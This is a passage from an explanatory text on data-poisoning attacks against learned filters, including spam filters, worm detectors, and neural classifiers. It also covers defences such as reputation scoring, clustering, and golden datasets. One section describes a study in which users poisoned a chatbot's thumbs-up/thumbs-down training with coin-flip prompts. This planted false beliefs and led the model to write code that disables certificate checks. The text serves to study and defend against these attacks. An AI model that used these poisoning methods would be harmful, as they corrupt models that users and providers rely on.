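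In simulations by Zheleva and colleagues, attackers who almost always reported correctly joined the trusted group even with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. When attackers owned 15% of all accounts, they made up less than 20% of the trusted group. The researchers concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless attackers own most of the accounts.

That conclusion understates the risk from false spam reports. With the threshold from the experiment on real data, a campaign can be classified as spam once its reporters' trust scores add up to 0.2% of the size of the trusted group. Attackers who make up 15% of the group, with scores close to 1, have about 75 times the trust they need. The provider could raise the threshold, but honest users would then often fail to reach it, since few of them report any particular campaign. Attackers can make this worse if they earn trust and then stop reporting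 spam.

Zheleva and colleagues expect little danger to personal mail, because malicious users would have to report the same message or a very similar one. Newsletters are easier targets, since the attacker can subscribe to them. Users who have put a newsletter on their list of approved senders would still receive it.

A successful false report can also damage the reputation system. Once the system has classified a newsletter as spam, subscribers who correctly report it as "not spam" lose trust. With β = 0.5, two such reports reduce a score of 0.9 to about 0.23. The attackers have then blocked the newsletter and reduced the influence of the voters most likely to object to their next attack. Zheleva and colleagues suggest that users should lose trust for disagreeing with a classification only if they do so within a limited time after it is made.

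### Finding accounts that vote together

Accounts controlled by one person may each behave normally but show a pattern when examined together. Suppose 500 accounts have each cast only 20 votes, marking mail from the same 20 obscure senders as "not spam". Independent users would be very unlikely to choose the same senders. A clustering method represents each account by its votes and looks for groups with unusually similar records.

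Ramachandran and colleagues developed a method of this type that could handle a large provider's data. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding bots that send spam from hijacked accounts. This is probably because an account can vote without sending anything, so a detector that looks only at outgoing mail would miss it. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) presents the method as part of a wider approach based on spammers' behaviour. The approach is meant to last longer than lists of bad network addresses, because bots have to act together and can't easily hide their coordination.

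An attacker can avoid forming clusters by using each account for only one campaign. In the earlier example, 2,000 new accounts would match the 200 honest reports once and never vote again, so they would show no pattern of repeated agreement. They would still all vote on the same campaign, but honest readers of a popular newsletter also vote on the same message when the filter blocks it by mistake.

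Clustering works best when combined with reporter reputation. If new accounts count for little, the attacker has to keep and reuse accounts, and each further vote makes them easier to link. An attacker can still mix in random votes or divide the accounts into small groups, but then needs more accounts for the same effect. Clustering can also wrongly flag honest users with similar tastes, such as people who subscribe to the same ten political newsletters and regularly move them out of the spam folder.

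### Checking a new filter before using it

A provider that fails to recognise false votes may still notice their effect on the filter. Bursztein recommends comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one. The provider can run both on the same mail while only the old one makes real decisions, try the new one on a small share of users, or test it on past mail. If the two disagree much more than usual, engineers can investigate before the new filter replaces the old one.

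An attacker who works slowly may pass this test. Suppose the provider investigates whenever more than 1% of verdicts change. False votes that change 0.5% of verdicts each week never trigger an investigation, but after ten weeks they may have changed 5%. Comparing the new filter with one from ten weeks earlier would reveal the difference, but by then many verdicts will also have changed for legitimate reasons. A targeted attack is even harder to detect. If a test covers ten million messages and only 2,000 are copies of the attacked newsletter, blocking every copy changes 0.02% of the verdicts.

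Bursztein also advises providers to maintain a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify accurately before release. Votes can't change the labels in this collection, so testing against it is a good way to catch broad damage. For example, if false reports made the filter block invoices in general, the provider would see it block the ordinary invoices in the collection.

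The collection can only reveal damage to the kinds of mail it contains. False votes for a new type of sales pitch, or false reports about one small company's newsletter, may not change the verdict on any message in it. The provider therefore has to keep adding recent messages labelled by people the attacker can't influence, such as a carefully chosen panel that rates randomly selected mail.

### Chatbots that learn from thumbs up and thumbs down

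Chatbot users can often rate a response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and some providers use these ratings to train later versions of the model. An attacker can supply these labels but can't write the responses being rated, because the model generates them, whereas a spammer writes the message but needs other people or fake accounts to label it.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user can get round this limitation by choosing the prompt. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a model to treat an imaginary animal called a wag as real. The prompt told the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, say either that the wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples or that no such species exists. The attacker gave the false answer a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down.

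The coin flip makes the model give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time. If the model always gave that answer, training could do little to make it more likely. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of tests. Of the study's two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it in 47% and Zephyr-7B-beta in 68%.

Hillel and colleagues mainly trained with a method called KTO, which uses single ratings. Let r be the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a response divided by the probability it had in a reference copy of the model. Let f be +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The method reduces the loss

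L = 1 − σ(f b (r − z))

where σ is the logistic function, b is a positive constant and z is a baseline that depends on the prompt. A thumbs up therefore makes the response more likely, and a thumbs down makes it less likely. The rating f determines the direction of the change, just as the label y did in logistic regression.

The training set contained 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers tested Zephyr on multiple-choice questions without the coin-flip instruction. It chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker had also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of each prompt, the figure was 65%. An attacker who could write the training examples directly achieved 97%, so lacking control over the text weakened the attack but did not prevent it. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test hardly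 changed.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the training data. In a test with false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. This rose to 80.7% with 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, and to 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other things and don't cancel them. Similarly, a rare word's score in SpamBayes depends mainly on the few messages that contain it.

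The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news, even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better on computer code, where 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000 led the model to switch off a check that a website's security certificate is valid in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to encourage something the model already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

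Hillel and colleagues also tested DPO, a training method that compares pairs of responses. The model chose the attacker's answer in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open ones. They describe these effects as comparable to KTO's, but the multiple-choice rate is far below the 65% above. The vulnerability isn't unique to KTO, but the training method seems to make a large difference.

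Hillel and colleagues used simulated user logs and small open models in their experiments, and could not assess the safeguards of commercial providers. A limit on ratings per user would make the attack harder for one person with one account. If each account could contribute ten ratings, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 poisoned ones. Honest users couldn't outvote these accounts, because each response appears in a private conversation where only the attacker rates it.

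## Getting good mail blocked when every attack message is labelled spam

If an attacker has no accounts that can vote, and careful recipients report every attack message as spam, premises 1 and 2 of the argument hold. The filter is then safe only if premise 3, that correctly labelled messages do little harm, is also true.

An attacker who wants good mail blocked benefits when users correctly report the attack messages as spam, because the filter becomes more likely to treat later ham containing the same words as spam. Barreno and colleagues judge that being able to add messages labelled ham would make integrity attacks easier but would give an availability attack like this one only a small advantage.

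The idea is nearly as old as SpamBayes. In December 2003, members of the project's mailing list discussed spam padded with random dictionary words, which they thought was meant to get past the filter. Kindred (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, asked whether the aim might instead be a "denial-of-service" attack that would make the filter treat everything as spam. Coe (2003), replying in the same thread, quotes another member, Tim Peters, who had just received a list of words such as "paleozoic" and "couscous" wrapped around an offer of free cable television. If he trained on that as ham, Peters wrote, "there's something wrong with *me*". Peters was right that the message should be labelled spam, but Kindred's attack depends on users labelling such messages that way.

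A few months later, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried it on a simple word-counting filter and a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They added 102 words to every spam message, drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 85% to 67%. That works out to an increase from 87 to roughly 235 legitimate messages blocked, or from 3.6% to 9.8% of all legitimate mail. A version of the filter that ignored uninformative words blocked less legitimate mail, but the share it blocked also tripled, from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

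In that experiment all the spam carried the extra words, so a similar real attack would need every large spammer to take part. Four years later, Nelson and colleagues showed that one sender who supplies 1% of the training messages can do more damage, if their messages are long enough.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 emails, which SpamOrHam later showed to its visitors. They then added attack messages labelled spam, each with an empty header and a whole word list as the body. One list was the 98,568-word dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a large sample of postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words.

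With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of the ham. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter at that error rate. The Aspell list did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings found in real mail.

The attack needs so few messages because most words are rare. It puts every listed word into about 2% of the spam, so a word that used to occur only in ham now scores above 0.5 unless it occurred in at least 2% of the ham. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a thesis that covers the same attacks, Barreno (2008) reports that the size of the training set and the proportion of spam in it made little difference compared with the attacker's share of the messages.

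Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attack on training sets of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is only about ten messages. Their results separate ham that lands in "unsure" from ham that SpamBayes calls spam:

| Attack, at 1% of the training set | Ham classified as ham | Ham classified as unsure | Ham classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell list | 66% | 23% | 12% |
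| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The last row is simulated because no one can send a message containing every possible token. It shows how much an attacker loses by not knowing the victim's vocabulary. A better word list would bring a real attack closer to that limit without requiring more messages.

### Why extra words never hurt the attacker

Nelson and colleagues treat the choice of words as an optimisation problem. Let a be the attack message, let m be the next good message, and let p hold the probability, as far as the attacker knows, that each word will appear in m. The attacker looks for the a that maximises

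E_{m∼p}[ I_a(m) ]

which is the expected index of m after SpamBayes has trained on a as spam. Two facts about SpamBayes make this easy to solve. Adding a word to the attack message changes the score of that word and of no other. And the index of a message doesn't fall when the score of one of its words rises. Each additional word can therefore only help the attacker or make no difference.

SpamBayes ignores tokens scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, which creates a small exception. A ham message with two tokens, scoring 0.01 and 0.39, has an index of 0.06. If an attack raises the weaker token to 0.41, the filter stops counting it, and the index drops to 0.01. This happens only when a token's score crosses the edge of the ignored band, and an attack that raises many scores by a large amount easily offsets the drop.

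An attacker who knows nothing about the next message should therefore send every possible word, or in practice a dictionary. An attacker who knows the message exactly needs only the words in it. Adding others would not weaken the attack, but would make it longer and easier to notice. Most attackers have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade. Nelson and colleagues left open which words such an attacker should choose when the length of the attack message is limited.

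### The focused attack

The focused attack aims at one message the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 ham messages at random as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who guesses each token of the target with a fixed probability and puts the correct guesses into spam. The attack messages carried headers copied from real spam, because an outsider can't freely choose what the headers contain.

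With 300 attack messages and 30% of the tokens guessed, the attack changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. Failing to guess a token weakens the attack only a little. In the messages that Nelson and colleagues examined closely, the scores of the guessed tokens usually rose a lot, while those of the others fell slightly because the total number of spam messages had grown.

An attacker can get a bid blocked by guessing only some of its words. Suppose the bid contains 20 words that count, each with a score of 0.1, so that its index is close to 0. To get it out of the ham category, the attacker needs to raise seven of the words, about a third, to 0.9. The index is then 0.16, just over the threshold for "unsure". Getting the bid into the spam folder takes 14 words, about two-thirds, which brings the index to 0.93.

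The number of attack messages in this experiment is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of that set's 5,000 messages. Either figure could be wrong, since they tested attack sizes in steps of two percentage points, and both 6% (300 messages) and 16% (800 messages) fit those steps. Barreno repeats "300" and "16%" but gives the training set size as 10,000, which would make the share 3%. The 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues omits the figures.

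Fortunately, little depends on them, because that article also reports focused attacks with about ten messages in a training set of 1,000:

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target classified as ham | Target classified as unsure | Target classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

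With 30% of the words guessed, the verdict changed on 70% of the targets. This is more than in the original experiment, which used a much larger share of attack messages. But nearly all of these targets ended up in "unsure", so a recipient who looks through that folder would still find the bid. The attacker must know well over half of the bid's words for the filter to classify it as spam most of the time.

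The accounts also disagree about how often the target was misclassified with 100 attack messages, 5,000 original messages and half the tokens guessed. Nelson and colleagues report 32%, whereas Barreno reports nearly 100%. Barreno's later figure is more credible, because it averages over 200 attacks and agrees with the table above. Barreno also mentions making sure that the borrowed headers described the format of the attack text correctly. If some headers in the earlier experiment gave the wrong format, SpamBayes may have failed to read part of the text, which would explain the weaker result.

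### Suppressing election mail

Some senders use fixed templates, so the attacker doesn't have to guess most of the message's wording. Jonker and colleagues chose Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research, among others, has used to elect its directors. Helios emails each voter an invitation containing the voter ID and password they need to vote. It takes no further action if they don't vote.

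Jonker and colleagues used 50 attack messages of 115 words each, the average length of a genuine Helios email. They alternated words from Helios templates with words from typical spam, producing lines such as "Remuneration Election Subsidiary Link". They expect that ordinary users would report such a message as spam even while waiting for mail from Helios, so the spam label is both likely and correct.

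They cleared Bogofilter's database and trained it on a collection of Enron mail with added spam, using 11,000 messages in the run they report in most detail. Then they fed it the attack messages one at a time, each labelled spam, and checked the spam scores of 12 genuine emails after each one. The genuine emails came from four invented elections, three from each. Their scores rose sharply after only a few attack messages, and some exceeded 99%, Bogofilter's default threshold for spam. A larger training set weakened the attack, but even with the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough.

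Fifty messages are less than 0.5% of 11,000, and none of them was longer than an ordinary email. However, the experiment shows only that the attack is feasible. Jonker and colleagues ran Bogofilter without a mail server or any other check, and assumed a victim who marks every attack message as spam. They add that in a real election, the attacker would need to know whom to write to and guess the wording of the genuine mail closely enough. The attack would also fail if voters noticed the missing invitation, if officials told them to check their spam folders, or if someone reran the election after an invitation turned up there.

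Bogofilter's auto-update option makes the victim's reports unnecessary, but only if the filter already classifies the attack messages as spam. If it classifies them as ham, it stores their words as evidence of ham, and the election mail becomes less likely to be blocked.

Jonker and colleagues did not try the attack on Gmail, so it is unknown whether it would have worked there. They avoided the test because real elections use Helios, and even a crude attempt might have trained Gmail to hide real invitations. For filters like SpamBayes and Bogofilter, the experiments refute premise 3 as long as somebody could carry out such an attack in practice, because every label was correct and a lost bid or vote is serious harm.

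### How long the messages have to be

The figure of 1% understates how much text the dictionary attack adds, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contains about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack contains 7 times as many. Both ratios imply that an original message has fewer than 300 tokens on average. One attack message is about as long as 300 normal ones, or a novel.

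Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, raised this point on the SpamBayes mailing list soon after the Berkeley paper appeared. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, the attacker would need 90 messages to get the Usenet list into the training data once. Putting each word into 101 spam messages would take 9,090 messages, almost as many as the original training set contained. The additional spam would also dilute the effect, because each word would then appear in only 0.7% of the spam instead of 2%.

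The filter could refuse to learn from long messages, which is a strong objection to the dictionary attack but hardly affects the focused one. The election experiment used messages of 115 words, and a limit low enough to stop them would also keep the filter from learning from ordinary mail.

An attacker may also be unable to guess the right words. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts a 2002 argument by Paul Graham, a pioneer of this type of filter, that the words that best identify a person's good mail are the names of friends and the terms of their work, which differ for each recipient and which spammers don't know. Graham was writing about evasion, but the same ignorance limits a dictionary attack. Stern and colleagues proposed a defence based on it, in which the filter gives less weight to words that a stranger could guess. But a contractor bidding for a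 job knows a rival bidder's name, its products and probably some of its staff, and these are the words that the focused attack needs.

### What the readers have to do

Nelson and colleagues' attacks work best against users who report spam conscientiously. In the earlier example of a rare word found mostly in ham, 101 attack messages stored as spam raised the word's score from 0.09 to 0.68. If users report 50 of them and the filter stores the other 51 as ham, the score rises only to 0.35, which is still weak evidence of ham. A filter that stores unreported mail as ham is therefore less exposed to this attack.

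Users can also leave a message out of training. Nelson and colleagues propose a test that rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate, and Mason thought it might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008) replied on the list that he already did something similar by intuition when training the filter by hand. Somebody who trains this way would probably notice a message containing 90,000 unrelated words. A short pill advertisement that mentions a supplier is much harder to recognise as an attack, and an organisation that retrains automatically on everyone's mail has nobody checking the messages.

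### Who would profit

Mason also wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the 2004 report. This isn't surprising for the dictionary attack, which works against the spammer for as long as the filter stays on. In the tests with 1,000 messages, SpamBayes put 80% of spam in the spam category before the Usenet attack and 99% after it. The spammer benefits only if users give up on the filter, and then all other spammers benefit equally. Stern and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. A spammer who leaves out the extra words gets more mail delivered than competitors who include them, so each has a reason to leave the attack to others.

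These incentives don't protect anyone against a focused attack. The contractor who blocks a competitor's bid doesn't have to share the benefit, doesn't care whether the attack messages sell anything, and needs the filter to stay on. Mason's observation is also weaker evidence here, because a focused attack might consist of a few dozen messages to one company that would look like ordinary spam. The victim might never learn that a bid was missing. The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

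Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". His only experimental evidence about attacks that block ham was the 2004 report, in which all the spam carried the extra words. The later experiments show that such attacks can be practical for a sender with a particular target and a fair idea of the target's words, at least where the filter relies on word scores alone.

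### One check among several

Many filters use word scores for only part of their decision. Nelson and colleagues say this about SpamAssassin, and Barreno adds that the attacks may have little overall effect on it. Suppose the learned word scores can contribute at most 3 of the 5 points SpamAssassin needs to call a message spam. Poisoning them completely would not block a bid that gets no points from the other tests, but it would block a newsletter that already has 2.5 points from them. Mail that looks slightly suspicious for other reasons is therefore the most exposed.

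The protection depends on how the filter combines its checks. If it adds up points from each check, the unpoisoned checks can outweigh the poisoned one. But if it blocks any message that fails a single check, the attacker needs to corrupt only one to block good mail. Google aims to make spammers get past several classifiers with the same message. This is good protection against spam, but if any one classifier could block a message by itself, an availability attack would have more classifiers to target.

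The proof that extra words never hurt the attacker also relies on SpamBayes giving each word its own score. A neural filter can learn from combinations of words, so a long list of dictionary words labelled spam might teach it mainly to recognise word lists. To get a competitor's bid blocked, the attacker might have to write spam that resembles the bid in phrasing as well as vocabulary. But the closer the resemblance, the more likely an honest reader is to take the message for a real bid and leave it in the inbox, without the spam label the attack needs.

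## Getting spam accepted without any false label

Correct labels help an attacker who wants good mail blocked, but they hinder one who wants spam accepted, because each sales pitch that readers report makes the next one more likely to go to the spam folder. An attacker who wants spam accepted therefore needs either a filter that generalises badly from correct spam labels, or harmless messages that are labelled ham and make the filter more likely to accept the pitch.

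### Features that the attacker plants and then drops

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, call an attacker *delusive* if all the samples they supply carry correct labels but contain features chosen to mislead the learner. They studied programs that learn to recognise computer worms, mainly one called Polygraph. The labels for these programs can be almost perfect, because a closely monitored server can check whether incoming traffic takes control of its software. Other researchers had attacked Polygraph by getting harmless traffic into its collection of worm samples. The server's check prevents that attack but not a delusive one.

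One of Polygraph's learners builds a signature from the byte strings that all its worm samples share. These are normally the strings the worm needs to exploit a particular flaw, because it can scramble most of its code but not these. In a *red herring attack*, the worm also carries strings it doesn't need. The learner includes them in its signature, and later copies of the worm avoid detection by leaving some of them out.

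In the randomised version, the attacker picks α unnecessary features and puts each into each copy of the worm with probability p. After the learner has seen s copies, the chance that a given feature was in all of them is p^s. The signature therefore contains about αp^s unnecessary features. It catches a new copy only if that copy contains them all, which has a probability of p raised to the power αp^s. The false negative rate, the share of new copies that escape, is

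F = 1 − p^(αp^s)

With 400 planted features, 100 samples and p = 0.995, each feature has a 61% chance of appearing in every sample, so about 242 of them end up in the signature. A new copy has a 30% chance of containing all 242, so about 70% of new copies escape.

A higher p gets more planted features into the signature, but also makes a new copy more likely to contain them. The best compromise is p = e^(−1/s), which for 100 samples is about 0.990 and lets 77% of copies escape. The formula then reduces to 1 − e^(−α/(es)), which depends only on α/s, the number of planted features per sample. A ratio of about 1.9 is enough for half of the copies to escape. The attacker has to decide in advance how long the attack should last. With p = 0.9, nearly every copy escapes after ten samples, but only about one in a thousand after 100.

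Newsome and colleagues tested the formula with a real attack on a web server. The attack already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they replaced with 400 two-byte features. They trained Polygraph on the resulting samples and tested each signature on 1,000 new samples. The false negative rates matched the formula's predictions.

An attacker who can tell when the learner has updated its signature can do better by planting all the features in every copy and then dropping them one at a time. After each drop, every copy escapes detection until the learner receives a copy without the dropped feature. In a simulation with a million vulnerable machines, Polygraph stopped an ordinary shape-changing worm after it infected 4,990. The worm infected 305,000 machines when its features were randomised and 330,000 when they were dropped one at a time, even though the simulation assumed that new signatures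 reached every machine instantly.

A mail filter would have the same weakness if it recognised a spam campaign by phrases that appear in every reported copy. The spammer could add a different selection of stock phrases to each copy. Even if every reader correctly reported their copy as spam, the filter could still fail to find a signature that catches the next one.

### Why adding up evidence helps

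The attack works so well against Polygraph because its signature requires every feature. Hamsa, another worm detector, stops adding features once its signature causes few enough false alarms. Newsome and colleagues found that, with the same 400 features, 100 samples and p = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies, compared with 70% for Polygraph.

Polygraph also has a Bayesian learner, which weighs evidence much as a spam filter does. For each feature, it divides the share of worm samples that contain the feature by the share of harmless samples that do. It then multiplies the ratios of the features it finds in traffic and blocks the traffic if the product exceeds a threshold. Planted features raise the score of worm copies that contain them, but a copy without them still gets the score of its necessary features.

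The protection depends on how the learner sets the threshold. Polygraph sets it so that only a small share of harmless traffic scores above it, so planted features that never occur in harmless traffic don't affect the threshold. If Polygraph instead set the threshold just below the lowest score of any known worm sample, the planted features would raise the threshold, and a worm that left one of them out would again get through.

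SpamBayes uses fixed thresholds and counts each word separately, so it resists this attack too. Suppose the word in the earlier example, which had occurred in 5 ham and 50 spam messages, is "pills". If a spammer sends 101 advertisements containing "pills" and padded with planted words, and they are stored as spam, the score of "pills" rises from 0.91 to 0.97. The word is then stronger evidence of spam when the spammer later drops the padding.

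Logistic regression also adds up evidence, but it is less safe because it adjusts the weights of all the words in a message together. Suppose an advertisement contains "pills" and nine planted words, and all ten weights start at 0. Each spam label raises the ten weights equally. Once they add up to 5, the filter gives the advertisement a spam probability of 0.993, but the weight of "pills" is only 0.5. A new advertisement with "pills" but none of the planted words gets a probability of 0.62, so a filter that blocks only above 0.9 accepts it. Other people's pill advertisements would raise the weight of "pills" further, so the attack works best for a product that nobody else is selling.

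### Spam that hides behind good mail

Newsome and colleagues also found the *correlated outlier attack* on the Bayesian learner. The attacker chooses features that tend to occur together in a small part of the harmless traffic, and puts only some of them into each malicious sample. Harmless traffic that contains all of them then looks more suspicious than the attack, so the learner can't catch the attack without also blocking that traffic.

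In a mail filter of this type, the attacker might choose ten technical terms that occur together in 5% of the ham, and put three of them, picked at random, in each spam message. Each term then occurs in 30% of the spam and 5% of the ham, a ratio of 6. A ham message with all ten terms scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A spam message scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the content it must include, such as the sales pitch. The ham message therefore scores higher unless that content occurs in fewer than about one in 280,000 ham messages.

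The spam labels are all correct, and the provider decides which kind of error the attack causes. It can catch the attacker's spam only by blocking 5% of its users' good mail, in which case the attack blocks good mail as the attacks in the previous section do. Otherwise, all of the attacker's spam gets through. A service with a false positive target as strict as Microsoft's would have to accept the spam or find other evidence against it.

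Newsome and colleagues argue that the attack applies to Bayesian spam filters, though the details depend on the filter and they did not test it on one. They expect it could work against a single user but wouldn't earn a spammer enough to be worthwhile. They suggest that the jargon of a whole profession might be a better choice. They also suggest using words from job offers, because a user who is waiting for one would suffer badly from a false positive. Such a user might therefore hesitate to report the spam, in which case the attack would also affect the label.

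### Harmless mail sent ahead of the campaign

A more direct way to get spam accepted is to first send harmless mail with the same features as the spam. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer whose pitch is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A reader would take this message as a warning, but SpamBayes extracts the same set of words from it as from the pitch. If readers keep the warning as ham, the filter learns to accept the pitch.

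The filter has to retrain on the decoys before the campaign begins. Barreno and colleagues add that words already strongly associated with spam, such as "Viagra", may be harder to make look legitimate. They offer this only as a hypothetical example, and their experiments are about getting good mail blocked.

The earlier example was a pitch with three words that count and an index of 0.99, in a SpamBayes filter trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. If the filter stored every decoy as ham, about 140 decoys containing the three words would lower the index to 0.15, and the pitch would reach the inbox.

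The result is very sensitive to disagreement among readers about whether the decoys are spam. If one decoy in ten enters training as spam, the attacker needs about 235 decoys. If one in four does, no number is enough, because the index never falls below about 0.2 and the filter still classifies the pitch as "unsure". The SpamOrHam volunteers disagreed with 10.5% of the organisers' ham labels, so a rate of one in ten is plausible even for good mail. The rate would probably be higher for a stranger's odd remark about watches.

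After the campaign starts, readers report the pitch and the filter begins to recover. With 140 decoys stored as ham, the filter needs about 520 reports before it blocks the pitch again, assuming it leaves unreported copies out of training. A filter that retrains weekly could also let the pitch through for up to a week, no matter how many people report it. The spammer therefore does best to send the whole campaign at once.

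Newsome and colleagues considered similar preparation by worm writers. One proposed defence for Polygraph was to take the harmless examples from recordings made before anybody could have known what the worm would look like. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can plant features in harmless traffic before having a worm, then build the worm around them. A spammer could likewise choose the vocabulary before the product, so training on last year's mail would not necessarily help.

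### The experiment with decoys

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested decoys called *pseudospam* on SpamBayes. Each decoy combined the text of a real ham message with the headers of the spam the attacker planned to send. A real attacker could take the text from newspaper articles or books. If the filter trains on these messages as ham, it learns to treat the spammer's headers as a sign of ham.

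The filter had learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Without an attack, it failed to recognise about 10% of the spam that used the attacker's headers. When decoys stored as ham made up 1% of the training set, it failed to recognise more than 80%. Both figures include messages the filter marked "unsure", so not all of this spam reached the inbox. (Nelson mentions a few hundred decoys, but 1% of this training set is only about 100 messages.) The attack had little effect on other mail because other senders' headers were different.

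Nelson also tested what happens when the user isn't fooled and labels the decoys spam. As the number of decoys grew, the share of ordinary spam that SpamBayes missed or called "unsure" rose to nearly 15%. Good mail was largely unaffected. The missed spam probably results from the small effect described earlier, in which a spam label lowers the scores of words not in the message. This effect is much weaker than that of a ham label, and it helps all spammers, not just the one who sent the decoys.

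Ham is a debatable label for these decoys. A newspaper article from a stranger is harmless, but nobody asked for it, and a spammer sends it in bulk. Nelson writes that users may "mistake" such messages for ham, which implies that a careful reader would call them spam. Nelson also finds the assumption behind this attack less convincing than the one behind attacks that need only spam labels.

The decoys could undermine the argument that poisoning by mail is a small threat in two ways. If a careful reader would call them ham, the labels are correct and the damage counts against premise 3. If a careful reader would call them spam but ordinary users regularly keep them, the attacker has found a kind of message that people predictably mislabel, which counts against premise 2. But the ham labels were assigned in the experiment rather than collected from users, so the results don't show how many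 users would keep the decoys. If nearly everybody would report them, the argument still holds.

A spammer can remove the doubt about the label by sending mail that people have requested. For example, a sender could run a free recipe newsletter for two months, with confirmed subscribers who enjoy it, and then use the same template and domain to sell pills. Every label would be correct, including the spam reports after the first pill advertisement. This takes more work than sending newspaper articles to strangers, but it doesn't require fake "not spam" votes or a careless reader.

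### Poisons close to a chosen target

Decoys that share words or headers with a spam pitch work on a filter that counts each word or header separately. A neural network instead converts each input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, which its last layer classifies. Two inputs that look different to a person can have almost the same representation. Two 2018 attacks, Poison Frogs and StingRay, exploit this.

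Shafahi and colleagues start with a target t that they want the network to misclassify, and a base image b from the class that they want it to choose. They then look for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's representation of x just before the last layer. The first term draws the poison toward the target in that representation, while the second keeps the poison looking like the base image, so that a person gives it the base image's label. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Training on the poison with that label moves the boundary between the classes so that the poison falls on the base image's side, and the nearby target ends up there too.

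In the experiment with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, and one poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. The network then misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell by at most 0.4 percentage points across all the trials. The attack made fish pass for dogs and dogs pass for fish, so the same method could in principle get spam accepted or good mail blocked.

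Retraining every layer makes the attack much harder because the network can then change its representation. In experiments, it learned to separate a single poison from the target again. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues started from many different base images and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. With 50 such poisons, attacks meant to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded about 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make it classify an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time with randomly chosen airplanes and 70% with airplanes that were already hard for the network to recognise. An unusual spam message might likewise be easier to get accepted than a typical one.

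StingRay starts from examples that already have the label the attacker wants and are close to the target. Suciu and colleagues illustrate it with a malicious Android app meant to get past a malware detector. The attacker takes a harmless app and gives it some of the malicious app's features, though not necessarily the most suspicious ones, so that whoever labels it will still call it harmless. The attacker repeats this until a practice copy of the detector accepts the malicious app.

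The attacker also checks how much the poison harms the detector's performance on other inputs. StingRay discards any poison that by itself noticeably harms the practice detector, and stops the attack if the poisons together do too much harm. Suciu and colleagues measure the harm by dividing the detector's performance after poisoning by its performance before. If accuracy falls from 78% to 77%, the ratio is 0.987. Users of an accurate classifier would notice such a drop sooner, so the attacker has less room to cause one.

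Suciu and colleagues built versions of StingRay for an image classifier, an Android malware detector and two systems that predict exploits and data breaches. For the image classifier, they updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. Shafahi and colleagues consider even the lowest of these shares, 12.5%, potentially unrealistic. Their own poisons made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

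### From pictures to mail

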